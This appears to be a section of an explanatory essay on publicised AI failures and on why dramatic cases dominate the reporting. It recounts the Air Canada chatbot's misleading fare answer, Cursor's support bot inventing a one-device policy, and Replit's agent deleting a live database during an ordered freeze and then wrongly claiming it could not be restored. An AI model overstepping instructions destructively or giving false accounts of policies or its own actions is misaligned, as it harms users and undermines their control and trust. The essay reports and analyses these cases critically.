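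Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and learned the real rule when the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

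A handover would have taken a few minutes of an employee's time. Even declining to answer and linking to the rule would probably have been enough for Moffatt to ask for the lower fare before flying. The chatbot's answer did include a link, but it didn't prevent the mistake, much as people in the citation experiments seldom opened the sources. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the error may not have been a language model's hallucination.

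#### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed the company's support address. A reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor was designed for one device per subscription as a security feature.

No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI system. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others complained and some said they were cancelling. A Cursor employee then replied there that the answer had come from a support bot and that people could use several machines. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised on the forum Hacker News and traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

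If the bot had replied that it didn't know the cause and had passed the problem on, the user might have waited several hours for an answer, annoyed about the logouts, and the company would have heard about the fault sooner. Instead, the bot attributed the logouts to a rule, which gave the user a reason to cancel. Users announced cancellations on Reddit, but it is unclear how many actually cancelled.

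#### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin found out only after the data was gone. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had acted without permission and called this a catastrophic failure.

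The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data by returning to an earlier version. He recovered the data that way. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and offered a refund. He also announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

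Asking first would have required one question and a wait for Lemkin's reply, which would not have delayed any work during a freeze. After the deletion, "I don't know whether you can restore it" would have been a better answer than a confident no, because it would have encouraged him to try at once. The agent's widely reported claim that it panicked explains very little, because the model produced it when Lemkin asked what had happened, and it is not a record of why the agent ran the command.

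### Why dramatic failures dominate reported cases

Users are most likely to publicise failures that are damaging, clear-cut or strange. Suppose, for example, that agents make 10,000 small mistakes and delete ten databases. If users publicise one in 1,000 of the small mistakes and nine in ten of the deletions, the public will read about ten small mistakes and nine deletions. Deletions would then make up almost half of the reported cases but only about 0.1% of the failures.

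Records of ordinary use contain far more small corrections than disasters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises two large studies of coding sessions as showing "persistent friction", and in one of them only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved versions. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents from many companies were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though some of the actions may have been simulations. That share would still mean about 8,000 irreversible actions per million, so harmful ones could be numerous even if they are rare.

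Reported cases also leave out failures that users did not pursue. Another traveller who got the same answer as Moffatt might have accepted the airline's refusal, or never applied for the reduction at all. A Cursor user who believed Sam might have bought a second subscription. Successful escalations are missing too, because an agent that asks before deleting a database and is told no is unlikely to make the news.
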